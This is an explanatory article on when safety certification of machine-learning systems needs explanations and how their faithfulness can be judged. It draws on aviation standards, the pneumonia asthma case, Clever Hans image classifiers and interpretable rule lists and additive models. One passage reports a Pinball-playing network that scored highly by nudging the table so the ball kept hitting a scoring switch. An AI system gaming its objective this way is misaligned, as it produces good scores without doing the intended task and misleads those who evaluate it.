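# Explanations in the certification of machine-learning systems: when they are needed and how their quality is measured

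## What is certification, and what counts as an explanation?

Certification is a formal finding, by an authority or an accredited body, that a system meets stated requirements. The applicant supplies the evidence, mostly tests, analyses and records. Engineers call it assurance evidence because its purpose is to justify confidence that the system is safe. This evidence is harder to assemble for machine learning because a model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and in most cases nobody can determine that behaviour by inspecting the finished model. One proposed remedy is to ask for explanations, meaning information that lets a person infer why the model gave an output or how it behaves in general. Regulators then have to decide when to demand explanations and how to tell a good one from a misleading one. The same problem arises outside safety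 engineering. For example, a lender that refuses a loan may owe the applicant its reasons, which are of little use if they misdescribe the lender's model.

### How authorities approve conventional software

Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, use "certification" to mean a third party's written assurance that a product, process or service conforms to specified requirements. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aeronautics, rail and car companies, describes industries that fit this definition to different degrees. In rail, an independent assessor examines the safety case, and one accepted argument is that the new system is at least as safe as a comparable one already in use. Car equipment has no certification of its own, but new vehicle models must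 conform to national and international norms, and manufacturers voluntarily adopt further safety standards.

Aviation is the clearest example of the method. The regulation is short. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) summarises it as requiring on-board equipment to do its intended job safely in all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. The detail is in industry standards that the authorities accept as a way of showing compliance. For software, the standard is DO-178C, called ED-12C in Europe.

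The work begins with a hazard assessment, in which engineers ask what would happen if a function failed and rate the severity. They use that rating to assign the software a level from A to E. The level determines how many of the standard's objectives the applicant must meet, and how many of those someone other than the author must verify.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Verified independently |
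|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries, or a crew much less able to fly | 69 | 18 |
| C | A significantly smaller safety margin or heavier crew workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Inconvenience, such as a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

The number of objectives rises most between levels D and C. It barely rises between B and A, where the extra effort goes into independent checking. In *AC 20-115D* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tells applicants that they should satisfy all the objectives for the assigned level.

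Much of that effort goes into traceability. Suppose a system is required to warn the crew if the aircraft descends below 500 feet with the landing gear up. Engineers break this requirement into smaller ones (read the altimeter, compare the reading with 500, read the gear switch, sound the horn), write code for each, and record which lines implement it and which tests exercise them. A reviewer can use this record to find requirements that nobody implemented and lines of code that serve no requirement, which could do something in flight that nobody specified.

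### Why the trace breaks when a model learns

Vidot and colleagues use the example of a runway detector. Nobody can write down every way a runway may look through every sensor, in every weather and light, so developers collect images, perhaps millions. Vidot and colleagues call this a "bet" that the data will complete the requirements.

The trace also fails at the lowest level of the design. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes the total on, usually after a further simple operation. If a layer of 50 units feeds another layer of 50, there are 2,500 weights between them. Training adjusts all of these together, a little at a time, until the network produces the right outputs on the training examples. No single weight implements a particular requirement, and changing one may shift many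 outputs slightly. Briefing slides on a draft standard for machine learning in aviation, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), report an industry consensus that the low-level design the machine produces does not trace directly to functional needs.

Part of the old method still applies to machine-learning software. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes software made up of code that carries out the model's arithmetic and a binary file of trained parameters. A code generator, itself subject to formal qualification, produces much of the code. The project treats the parameter file under DO-178C's existing category for data that influences a program without changing its code. Engineers can trace the code to requirements in the usual way, since "multiply these numbers and add them" is a valid requirement. But the weight the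 estimator reports on a given flight depends on the parameter file.

A standard check on test quality also gives almost no information when applied to neural networks. In ordinary code, engineers measure how much of the program's structure their tests have exercised, and a branch that no test has reached points to a missing test or a missing requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons of a network to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage.

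Authorities have responded by keeping learned components away from the most dangerous functions. In March 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said it would initially not accept machine-learning components containing items at levels A or B. The draft standard likewise goes no higher than level C. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

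### What an explanation is

Vidot and colleagues argue that conventional software needed no separate explanation because a reviewer could interpret each line using the requirements and the trace together. This is close to the definition given by Delseny and colleagues, in which an explanation helps a person complete a mental model of a system, and the person understands the system once they can infer how it will behave without relying on experiments. By this definition, a table of test results is not an explanation, however long it is, because it reports experiments and leaves the reader to guess what happens between the tested points.

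The white paper describes explanations along two dimensions, interpretability and completeness. Interpretability is how well a description connects with what the person already has in mind. For example, someone who sees a series of pictures of a falling ball recognises the usual path of a falling body. Completeness is how well the description serves the person's goal, and it has two parts, precision and scope. Precision concerns how much detail the person needs to draw the right inference. Predicting where a ball will land, for instance, doesn't require general relativity. Scope is the set of conditions under which the explanation holds at that precision. A rule for falling balls that ignores the air works for a cannonball but not for a balloon.

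The two dimensions conflict. A full list of a runway detector's weights describes it exactly, but no one can infer anything from it. The explanation "it looks for two long converging edges" is easy to understand but leaves out how the detector behaves in fog. Making every part of a system readable is not enough either. Delseny and colleagues recall the expert systems of the 1990s, which reasoned with explicit if-then rules. A specialist could read and correct any rule, but there were so many rules, and their selection was so opaque, that users still needed a synthesis to follow a particular decision.

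EASA similarly defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results, but adds that the information must come when the person can use it. EASA uses "explanation" only for the information itself.

### The kinds of explanation

An invented lender can illustrate most of the kinds of explanation in use. An *interpretable model* is one simple enough for a person to follow directly, such as this lender's scorecard. It adds one point for every 1,000 euros of income, then subtracts one for every 1,000 euros of debt and ten for each missed payment. The lender approves applicants who score ten or more. An applicant with an income of 28,000 euros, debts of 12,000 euros and two missed payments scores 28 − 12 − 20 = −4, so the lender refuses.

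A *feature attribution* gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output, often relative to a reference case. For example, a reference applicant who earns 35,000, owes 10,000 and has missed no payments scores 25. Relative to this applicant, the refused applicant loses 7 points on income, 2 on debt and 20 on missed payments, which accounts for the whole fall from 25 to −4. For an image, the attribution is usually a *saliency map*, a heat map over the picture. A saliency map for a runway detector would colour the pixels that contributed most to the answer "runway".

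A *rationale* marks part of the input as the reason for the output, without attaching numbers. A model that sorts maintenance reports might mark the words "oil on the fan blades" as its reason for sending a report to the engine shop. A *counterfactual explanation* states a change in the input that would have changed the output. With no missed payments, the applicant would have scored 16 and received the loan. An income of 42,000 would also have been enough, giving a score of exactly ten. One refusal can therefore have several true counterfactuals, and somebody has to choose which to report.

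Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, as the applicant's attribution does, and a global explanation covers the whole model, as the scorecard does. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of questions about the input, provides both, because the path from root to leaf explains one output and the full tree explains every output. Delseny and colleagues add that such a tree can provide the low-level requirements for the code, which restores the lower half of the trace.

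### Convincing and true are different properties

Anyone can check the scorecard's attributions by arithmetic. People cannot follow a large neural network directly, so developers use a separate method to explain its output. The result is called a *post hoc explanation*, and it can misdescribe how the model works.

Suppose a second lender uses a network that has in effect learned to refuse everyone from one district and approve everyone else. Of the 200 applicants in the lender's records, 100 are from that district, and 90 of those earn less than 30,000 euros. Of the 100 from elsewhere, 90 earn more than that. The lender's explanation method uses only financial features, and its explanation is that the model refuses people who earn less than 30,000 euros. This rule matches the model's decision for 180 of the 200 applicants, and it is what a loan officer would expect. But an applicant from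 the district who earns 28,000 euros, believes the explanation and reapplies after finding a job at 50,000 will be refused again.

The income rule has high *plausibility* (people find it convincing) but lacks *faithfulness* (accuracy about the model's behaviour). It fails as an explanation under the white paper's definition because it leads the applicant to a false inference about what the model will do. It also leaves out that the lender is sorting people by address, which is the fact a regulator would most want to know.

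An explanation can also be faithful to the model but look wrong. Delseny and colleagues mention the well-known case of an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A saliency map that highlighted the snow instead of the animal would be faithful, and it would be the most useful picture available to a developer, even though it would look like a malfunction of the explanation method.

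### Who wants to know what

EASA, Vidot and colleagues, and Delseny and colleagues each list the people who need explanations, and the lists largely agree. The operator, for instance a pilot or an air traffic controller, wants to know whether to act on an output now. Operators need a brief explanation quickly, in the terms of the task, and how much detail they need depends on their role in the system's decisions. The developer, who has weeks to investigate, wants to know which inputs drive which outputs, where the model performs badly and whether it has learned to rely on an irrelevant cue, such as snow in the background of an image.

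An authority wants grounds for believing that the model does what the applicant intends and nothing else. Delseny and colleagues point out that it may also ask the applicant to demonstrate that the operator's explanations work, so it can assess explanations as well as use them. An investigator starts from one recorded case after an accident and has to find both the cause and the other circumstances in which the same fault would appear. In conventional software, an engineer can often identify those circumstances from the code, but in a learned model they result from training and nobody wrote them down.

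The person affected by a decision, such as the loan applicant, never operates the system but wants to know why the decision went against them, whether it rests on a mistake, and what they could change. The scorecard's counterfactual is a good answer to the last question, but it would be of little use to the investigator, who needs to know about other cases.

### The two open questions

Delseny and colleagues, a working group in the French-Canadian research programme DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), identified seven main challenges in certifying machine learning, one of which was explainability. Their open questions about it included to what extent certification needs explainability, if at all, when an explanation is acceptable, and what metrics could establish how much confidence it deserves. In 2021 they judged that the means of producing accurate explanations were not fully reliable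 and might not even be feasible, and that concrete methods for showing that an explanation is correct were still lacking.

The answer to the first question depends partly on the answer to the second. An authority that demanded an explanation from the second lender but could not test it would probably have accepted the income rule.

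## Is testing enough, or does safety approval need explanations too?

An authority that cannot tell a good explanation from a misleading one might test models thoroughly and approve them on the results alone. The usual argument against this has three premises: tests sample only some of the conditions a system will meet, a model can pass them for reasons that fail elsewhere, and explanations can reveal those reasons before approval. If all three are true, an authority that relies on testing alone will approve some systems that it would have rejected after seeing an explanation.

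Testing can give good evidence that a detector rarely fails and still miss a rare condition in which it always fails. Suppose a runway detector makes no mistakes on a random sample of 3,000 images from the flights it will serve. A detector that failed on one image in 1,000 would pass this test only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the makers can be fairly confident that their detector's true failure rate is lower. But if it always fails in a certain kind of glare, which occurs in one image in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that the sample contains no such image. The failure rate estimate also assumes that aircraft will keep flying in the conditions the sample came from.

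Testers of ordinary software don't have to try every input. If a warning sounds correctly at 480 feet, they can trust it at 470, because the same line of code handles both. For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts on certification and explainable AI (XAI), one of whom observed that this "uniformity hypothesis" fails for machine learning. It is hard to find groups of inputs that a learned model is sure to treat alike, so a test on one image is weaker evidence of how the model will handle similar images.

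The other two premises rest on cases.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s a large research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount what happened in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.)

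A third method learned if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read the rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

Suppose, for illustration, that 11 in 100 of all patients die, and that 5 in 100 asthmatics die with intensive care but 20 in 100 would die without it. A model trained on the hospital's records would predict a 5% risk of death for asthmatics, well below average. If the hospital used the model to decide whom to treat at home, it would send asthmatics home, where their risk is 20%. More testing on the same kind of records would not reveal the problem, because the asthmatics in the test set also received intensive care, so a model that had learned to rate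 asthmatics as low-risk would score better than one that hadn't.

Nobody looked inside the neural networks. The researchers found the asthma rule in the readable model and inferred that the networks must have learned it too. They knew several ways to repair the problem, such as retraining without the asthmatics, but they gave up on the networks because they could not tell what else needed repair. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned that pregnancy is protective. The project went ahead with logistic regression, in which anyone could correct the weight on asthma by hand.

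Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reanalysed data from 14,199 of the project's patients with a newer kind of readable model, which adds up a separate graph for each feature and for a few pairs of features. They found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and they suspected the same cause. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.843 of logistic regression, which is relevant to whether regulators should insist on simple models. The case strongly supports the second premise of the argument about testing. It supports the third only for models that people can read directly, because nobody tried a post hoc explanation of the networks.

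A defender of testing could argue that the models correctly predicted what they were trained to predict, which was who dies under the usual care, when the hospitals needed to know who would die without it. On this view, the mistake was in the choice of data, and carefully checking where the records came from would have revealed it without inspecting any model. That is fair, but the mistake is much easier to see once somebody has read the rule.

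### Image classifiers that used the wrong cue

Researchers call this kind of failure the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that people long believed could count. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to the questioner's small movements, and that the horse failed when the questioner did not know the answer.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a modern case of the Clever Hans effect in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. They used saliency maps to examine two image classifiers, a deep neural network and an older type of model, which both scored excellently on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. For a horse picture, the neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's map highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse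 pictures carried such a tag, and nobody had noticed until then.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then altered the pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older model's confidence in "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model's answer switched from "car" to "horse". These tests are important for certification because they confirmed what the heat map had only suggested, so people can accept the conclusion without trusting the heat map.

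The neural network also had a fault. It accepted only square images, so the software padded the edges of the others, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use the padding as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye. They found it only when they used a program to group the heat maps by similarity, which separated the aeroplane pictures into distinct clusters. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

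They also studied a network that played the video game Pinball better than people do. Its heat maps did not highlight the flippers. The network had learned to nudge the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. On a real machine, that nudging would soon end the game. Measuring more game scores would not have exposed the trick, because it produced excellent scores.

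The third premise therefore holds in some real cases, but experts can examine an explanation and still miss the fault. Explanations are also not the only way to find a fault, as Pfungst's experiment shows. *Chemical and biological language models in molecular design* describes networks that seemed to have learned how drug molecules bind to proteins but had largely memorised similar molecules. Researchers established this by using control calculations together with explanations. The problem persists, and *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a 2026 review, lists medical-imaging models that rely on hospital identifiers and the properties of particular scanners.

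### How far a drug trial resembles a model test

Medicine often manages without explanations, and the philosopher Alex John London has argued that it should treat machine learning the same way. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, disagree with him but set out his examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century though how it works is still uncertain. A convincing theory can even do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer returning, until clinical trials showed that this was false. If a regulator turns down an accurate opaque model in favour of a readable one that makes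 more mistakes, some patients will get the wrong diagnosis.

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) compares trust in AI models with trust in medicines. People trust paracetamol because it has been through trials and because they trust the institutions that oversee medicines. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can likewise trust a model they don't understand, provided it is reliable and its use has an acceptable ethical justification.

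But a drug trial and an ordinary model test measure different things. In a randomised trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others, and count how many in each group recover. In the usual test of a model, they compare its outputs with stored answers, without changing any patient's treatment. The pneumonia networks did well on this kind of test. A trial in which hospitals acted on the networks' advice would probably have exposed the asthma rule, but only after asthmatics had been sent home and died. The project did plan a clinical trial, but the researchers kept the networks out of it because they could not tell what the networks had learned. Drug trials can also harm patients, so developers first run laboratory, animal and small human studies. Approving models the way drugs are approved would require an equivalent of these early studies, and a check on the model's reasons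 is one candidate.

Conditions also change faster for a model than for a drug. A drug is the same compound in every hospital, and human biology changes slowly, but a model's inputs can change in an afternoon when a hospital installs a new scanner. Drug regulators partly address changing conditions by approving a drug for particular uses and monitoring for harm after approval. An authority could do the same for models, and this should work fairly well for changes that people can see, such as a new scanner. It works badly when nobody knows which changes matter. An operator who doesn't know that a classifier depends on source tags has no reason to test it again when the tags disappear. Explanations can improve even a very good test programme by indicating which changes should trigger a new test. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes the similarly limited view that opacity in medical models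 is a problem insofar as it threatens their performance in new settings or the joint decisions of clinician and machine.

Another reply to London is based on those joint decisions. Hatherley and colleagues point out that a more accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if the doctor acts on it properly, and doctors may ignore a model they cannot interpret. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, argues on similar grounds that even someone who cares only about outcomes has reason to want explanations, because people often rely on accurate systems too little or too much. Experiments on human oversight have to test whether explanations correct this, and Buijsman concedes that today's explanations typically fall short. He requires only that the final decision be explainable, and an organisation can often arrange the work so that a person can explain that decision without referring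 to the opaque model that assisted them.

That solution is not available for a function that acts without a person in between. Blackman makes much the same distinction in a 2025 review of the medical debate, finding the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### Whether other checks can do the same work

Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), questions whether there is a "black box problem" at all. As Buijsman summarises her approach, she asks what people want explanations for and whether they could achieve it without them. If they want to be justified in believing an output, a reliable system is enough. If they want to prevent discrimination, they can compare outcomes across groups. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* likewise recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes.

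This works very well on the second lender from the previous section. A table of refusal rates by district would have shown 100% and 0%, immediately revealing the disparity that the income rule hid.

Comparing outcomes is a good way to confirm a suspected problem, but without a suspicion it is hard to know which groups to compare. The pneumonia data had 46 features, few enough to check one by one, but these form 1,035 pairs, and a dangerous pattern may involve more than two features. The source tag in the horse pictures was not a recorded feature, so no table could have included it.

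Some defenders of opaque models ask for more than good test results. According to Buijsman, Durán and Jongsma count a system as reliable only if expert knowledge also supports how it uses its inputs. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might pass a technical test, but it would fail this condition because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality. An assessor can apply the condition to that program by looking at its inputs. The horse classifier's input was a suitable photograph, but the model used the wrong part of it, so an assessor would need some kind of explanation to apply the condition there.

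Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that explanations should be required for particular decisions, not for the system that makes them. The catch, according to Robbins, is that an explanation helps only people who already know which considerations are acceptable, and those people could write an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. This argument goes too far, because people can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones. The pneumonia researchers could see at a glance that the asthma rule was dangerous, but none of them could have written a full set of rules for predicting death.

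A thought experiment by Babic and colleagues has a similar weakness, because it is about trust, which a certifier isn't trying to produce. They imagine a program for allocating donor organs that is simple, transparent and fair, except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. The example does show that understanding doesn't guarantee trust, since people who understood the program would trust it less. But a certifier who could read the program would find the rule about the car and have it removed.

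### False reassurance

Babic and colleagues regard post hoc explanations as "fool's gold", and this objection should worry certifiers most. One popular method, LIME, takes a single output of a complex model and fits a much simpler model that matches it for that case. The simple model is in effect a straight line touching a curve, so it cannot match the complex model everywhere.

Suppose that a model's risk score for a patient with temperature T is (T − 37)², so that both fever and low body temperature count as dangerous. The slope of this curve is 4 points per degree at 39 °C and −4 at 35 °C. The explanation "a higher temperature raises the risk" is therefore right for a patient at 39 °C but wrong for one at 35 °C. A doctor who takes it as a general account of the model will be more confident than before but wrong about how temperature affects the score of patients below 37 °C.

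Hatherley and colleagues, who favour interpretable models, share much of this distrust. A post hoc explanation adds a second source of uncertainty, because the user must ask whether the explanation is faithful as well as whether the model is right. Such explanations are also often very incomplete. If a model marks a scan "high risk" and highlights one region, a doctor who disagrees has been given little reason to change her mind.

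*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can improve users' working knowledge of a system, make teams of clinicians and machines more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. In certification, the risk of relying on an approximate explanation also depends on what it is used for. If the heat map that highlighted the tag for Lapuschkin and colleagues had been unfaithful, they would have wasted an afternoon altering pictures to no effect. If they had seen nothing suspicious and concluded that the model was sound, an unfaithful heat map could have done far more harm. Approximate explanations are therefore much safer for finding faults than for proving there are none, where nearly all the danger of false reassurance lies. That danger is greater if the applicant has a motive to manipulate the explanation.

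### Are people held to a lower standard?

People are not transparent either. Hatherley and colleagues cite Zerilli and others, who observe that people are often mistaken about their real motives and invent justifications afterwards. Fresz and colleagues interviewed an expert with a background in neuroscience who thought that the certification requirements for AI are stricter than people could ever meet. The expert also thought that the only true explanation of a model is its complete calculation from input to output.

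The last point sets too high a standard for explanations, which only have to support correct inferences about what the model will do. The complaint about unequal standards is stronger, because aviation authorities license pilots based on examinations and test flights, without requiring an explanation of how their brains work.

A pilot's examiner already knows a great deal about how people fail. The examiner doesn't need to check whether a candidate who can recognise a runway in sunshine will still recognise it with a caption in the corner of the window. Examiners have no such background knowledge about a neural network. An error in a model may also appear in every aircraft that carries it, whereas pilots tend to make different mistakes. In many cases, the model would replace conventional software, in which a reviewer can trace every line to a requirement. Approving the model without that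 traceability would relax the standard applied to the software.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that the comparison with human beings is a powerful argument against banning opaque systems outright, but they deny that it removes the advantages of interpretable systems. Another expert in the Fresz study suggested that certification may need to change its basis altogether and, for example, approve AI in traffic if it can be expected to reduce deaths and injuries. That would treat people and machines alike, but the authority would still need to know that the expected reduction will hold on roads where nobody tested the system.

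### What certification experts expect

Between January and March 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed experts who came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. They recruited the experts through their own networks for their knowledge of both certification and explanation methods. One group expected explanations to play a minor role in certification, either because other measures such as performance thresholds would be enough or because explanation methods could never be robust and comprehensive enough for complex applications. The other group, which included many who had used explanations successfully, thought they belonged in certification as one small piece of evidence alongside testing, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has some property) and human inspection.

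In the researchers' summary, three interviewees expected a low impact on certification, three low to medium, eight medium, one medium to high, and none high. All five who were actively researching explanation methods expected a medium impact or more, compared with four of the other ten. A sample of 15 people proves little, but the difference suggests that enthusiasm depends partly on profession.

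*The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Decker, Gross and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar division in 36 interviews, largely with people in industry. Some interviewees wanted certifiers to test the model as a black box, using datasets that only the authority could see, and to consider only function, performance and statistics. Others expected authorities to demand that developers understand their models in depth. Only two of the 36 were certification engineers, so these are mostly the expectations of applicants.

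Two of the experts in the Fresz study raised a problem that neither camp has solved. Certifiers today check whether a manufacturer's evidence conforms to the relevant standard, but they assume that the evidence is correct and have no process for checking it. This assumption is usually reasonable for a conventional test report, which is generally false only if somebody was careless or lied, but an explanation can be false even when everyone acted in good faith and followed the procedure exactly. Either manufacturers must guarantee that their explanations are correct, which Fresz and colleagues think is hardly possible with current methods, or certifiers must learn enough about the methods to judge how each explanation was produced.

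### Explanations inside a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. Decker and colleagues were told that explanations cannot establish a safety claim by themselves but could support one alongside other evidence. One difficulty is that safety engineers argue from causes, while a model learns correlations. Many safety engineers also did not know the explanation methods. However, Fresz and colleagues note that ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, already recommends analysing whether a model's decisions rest on relevant data or on artefacts. They add that developers can make the result a pass-or-fail criterion. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes a framework for using explanations in the health service's safety work.

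For a runway detector, the top claim might be that it finds the runway in all approved conditions. Test results directly support this claim for the conditions in the test set. To extend it to untested conditions, the applicant needs a second claim, that the detector responds to the runway itself rather than to something that appeared alongside runways in the training images. Explanations can serve as evidence for this second claim. The applicant could compute heat maps for the whole test set, group them by similarity, and investigate every group that highlights something other than a runway. If one group highlights the approach lights, engineers can remove the lights from those images and measure how often the detector still finds the runway. The safety case would then include both the heat maps and the new test results, with the test results as the stronger evidence.

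The case is harder when the search finds nothing. That result supports the second claim only to the extent that the method would have found a bad cue if there had been one. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked through heat maps for every class and missed the blue padding. If they had been applicants and had stopped there, their file would have contained no warning about aeroplanes, and a certifier who checked it only for conformity would have had no reason to reject it.

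## Should regulators require models that people can read directly?

If people can read a model directly, the certifier has less need to search heat maps for a hidden cue. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model does as well. She reasons that a post hoc explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong, and that interpretable models often predict just as well, at least on tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet).

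### Must a post hoc explanation be wrong?

An explanation that reproduced everything a model computes would be equal to the model, so the original would be unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere. Rudin adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and that people who can't tell whether an explanation is correct can trust neither it nor the model.

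The second lender's income rule has this rate of agreement, since it matched the model on 180 of 200 applicants. Its errors are concentrated in two groups. The rule is wrong about every applicant from the district who earns more than 30,000 euros and every applicant from elsewhere who earns less.

Even an explanation that always agrees with a model's predictions may not show how the model makes them. US courts use a commercial score called COMPAS in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that it relied on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an approximation can rely on race even if COMPAS never uses it.

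Her premise holds for explanations that stand in for the whole model, but not for narrower statements. "With no missed payments, you would have received the loan" can be exactly true of a black box, and anyone with access can check it by running the model on the altered application. But such a statement leaves out nearly everything else about the model, which is a serious limitation for a certifier who wants to know that nothing else is wrong.

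### How an assessor checks a rule list

As an alternative to COMPAS, Rudin offers a list of three if-then rules that a program called CORELS learned from Florida records. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

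| Age | 0–1 prior offences | 2–3 prior offences | More than 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20, men | Arrest | Arrest | Arrest |
| 18–20, women | No arrest | No arrest | Arrest |
| 21–23 | No arrest | Arrest | Arrest |
| 24 and over | No arrest | No arrest | Arrest |

CORELS keeps the list short by minimising *E* + *λS*, where *E* is the fraction of training cases the list gets wrong, *S* is the number of rules and *λ* is a penalty for each rule. If *λ* is 0.01, a fourth rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

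An assessor could test this model completely with twelve cases, because it treats everyone in a cell alike. The table also shows that, oddly, the model predicts that a woman with three prior offences will be arrested if she is 22, but not if she is 19. The assessor could ask how many such women were in the data, and whether the law allows sex to decide the outcome for people under 21. The assessor could also see that the model leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS leaves it out too, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

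Short models also give clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

Assessors can also check a scorecard against outcomes if it states a risk for each score. In one that Rudin reproduces, a score of 1 means a 50% risk of arrest within three years and a score of 2 means 73.1%. An assessor can check whether about 73.1% of the people who scored 2 were arrested in that time.

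### How an assessor checks an additive model

An additive model replaces the scorecard's points with a curve for each feature. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) gives the general form:

F(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a starting value and each f is a curve learned from the data. When the model predicts a probability, F is usually the log-odds, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−F)). Caruana and colleagues used this kind of model on the pneumonia data, with extra graphs for a few pairs of features. Microsoft Research developed the best-known version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM). *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out that an EBM's explanations of single predictions are exact, because the prediction is the sum of the contributions.

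Suppose a pneumonia model starts at −2.1, adds 0.8 for a patient's age and 0.2 for her temperature, and subtracts 0.6 because she has asthma. The total is −1.7, which corresponds to a risk of about 15%. Without the asthma term, the total would be −1.1 and the risk about 25%. An assessor who reviewed the model's curves with a doctor would see that asthma appears to protect this patient and ask why. They would also look for sudden jumps in the curves and for parts based on very few patients.

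The developers could then set the asthma curve to zero. Deleting the asthma column and retraining would be riskier, because the model might learn the same pattern from inhaler prescriptions.

An additive model's curves show exactly how the model makes its predictions, but they may misrepresent the disease. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) found in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs* that different methods of fitting additive models do not always learn the same things, and that it is unclear which to believe when their explanations conflict. An assessor could ask the applicant to fit the model by two or three methods and closely examine any curve that changes.

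### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Rudin's evidence that interpretable models perform as well as black boxes came largely from her own field work. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and correcting the data improved it significantly. She also cites a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. Entrants were supposed to build a black box and then explain it, but interpretable models did as well, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

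Larger comparisons have since supported her on tabular data. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets, though this advantage shrank over time. Results also depended heavily on the paper. For AUC, differences between papers accounted for 97% of the variation that the recorded features of the datasets and models did not explain.

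But boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, are harder to beat than neural networks. They generally outperform neural networks on tabular data, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026). Two other studies found almost no difference between EBMs and boosted trees. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), the EBM had an AUC of 0.8430, against 0.8439 and 0.8430 for two boosted-tree programs. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the EBM averaged 0.9080 on 24 real-world datasets, and LightGBM, another boosted-tree program, averaged 0.9094.

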